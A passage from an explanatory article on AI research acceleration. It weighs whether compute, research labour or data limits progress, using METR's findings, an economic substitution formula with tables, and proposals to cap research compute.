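The team applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued.

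To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared training compute with time horizons within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay nearly the same. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, on which the claim about research depends. Researchers and compute both increased between 2019 and 2025, so a model in which labour drives progress could have fitted the same history.

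The team acknowledges that leaving out labour rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human labour as a second input. If human labour and compute both grow more slowly, the forecast hardly changes. If AI labour keeps growing while compute growth slows, the same equation gives a smaller delay.

### How far labour can replace compute

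METR's finding seems to contradict the compute-only model, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws a more limited conclusion. It splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report strengthens the case for the first step most. On the second, a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which Davidson considers more plausible.

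A standard formula from economics makes the difference concrete:

R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is the speed of research, L is labour and E is experiment compute, all equal to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour replaces compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^0.55 × E^0.45, the version that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses. With compute held at 1, the speed of research is:

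| Research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Overall progress speeds up less than research, because part of it comes from larger training runs. If methods supply 60 to 80 per cent of progress, σ = 0.25 allows an overall speed-up of at most about 1.2, which is below the 1.3 that METR says would not surprise it. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.7 to 2.0. Anthropic could therefore have nearly doubled its pace and be about to stall, or it could still have plenty of room to speed up. METR expects no obvious bottleneck over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists the absence of strong diminishing returns among METR's conclusions. That favours the higher values of σ, but most of the evidence for it is not public.

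Estimates of how much labour it takes to double overall progress differ for the same reason. With σ = 1 and the same range for methods, doubling takes 4.4 to 6 times as much labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, for labour that works faster, and puts the figure implied by another forecasting model at around 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Staff reported a fourfold uplift, so this implies about 40 times. A figure this high makes sense only if labour is a poor substitute for compute, or if the real uplift was smaller than staff reported.

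Tadepalli disputes the premise that only labour increased. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If both inputs rise by the same factor, the exponents imply that labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect and compute for 45 per cent. That split divides METR's 80 per cent into 44 points for AI and 36 for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, quotes one Anthropic researcher who reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

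The argument depends on Anthropic having made that adjustment. Steady growth in compute can't explain a change of pace by itself, because compute was already growing quickly when progress was slower. Davidson notes that compute growth hasn't accelerated, and You's fourfold yearly rate covers the whole period since 2023. Tadepalli could still be right if Anthropic shifted compute from other uses to experiments. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with such a shift but doesn't establish it. Barlark also reports that Tadepalli concedes AI deserves more of the credit if extra compute becomes steeply more expensive, as it may when chips are scarce.

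### Observations that would separate the cases

Each case assumes that its own input is hard to replace. The compute case assumes that neither clever researchers nor AI agents can learn much without running experiments. The data case assumes that compute can't generate good tasks and grade them. The labour case assumes that better choices of experiment can make up for having fewer. These assumptions lead to different predictions:

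| Change, with other inputs fixed | If compute limits | If data limits | If ideas and labour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the experiment compute | Research speeds up clearly | Little effect | Little effect |
| New expert-graded tasks in a weak subject | Small gain | Large gain, mainly in that subject | Small gain |
| Many more AI researchers | Brief gain, then a stall | Gain only if they can write good tasks | Lasting gain |

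A laboratory could run the first test by giving randomly chosen teams more chips for a few months. It could run the second by adding tasks in one neglected science and checking whether scores also rise in the others. If larger training runs closed the gaps between subjects without new tasks, that would be strong evidence against von Werra's account.

The third test is already under way at Anthropic, but outsiders need to know how compute for experiments changed over the same months. Compute is easier to verify than ideas or data quality, which have no comparable unit. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

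Capping research compute would be the most direct test of whether compute limits progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose their compute use to auditors and, from January 2027, devote no more than 15 per cent of their compute to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research speeds itself up, by a year. Researchers and AI agents would keep working but could run far fewer experiments. Progress should slow within months if compute is the limit, whereas the index scores should keep rising at nearly the same rate if labour can replace compute.
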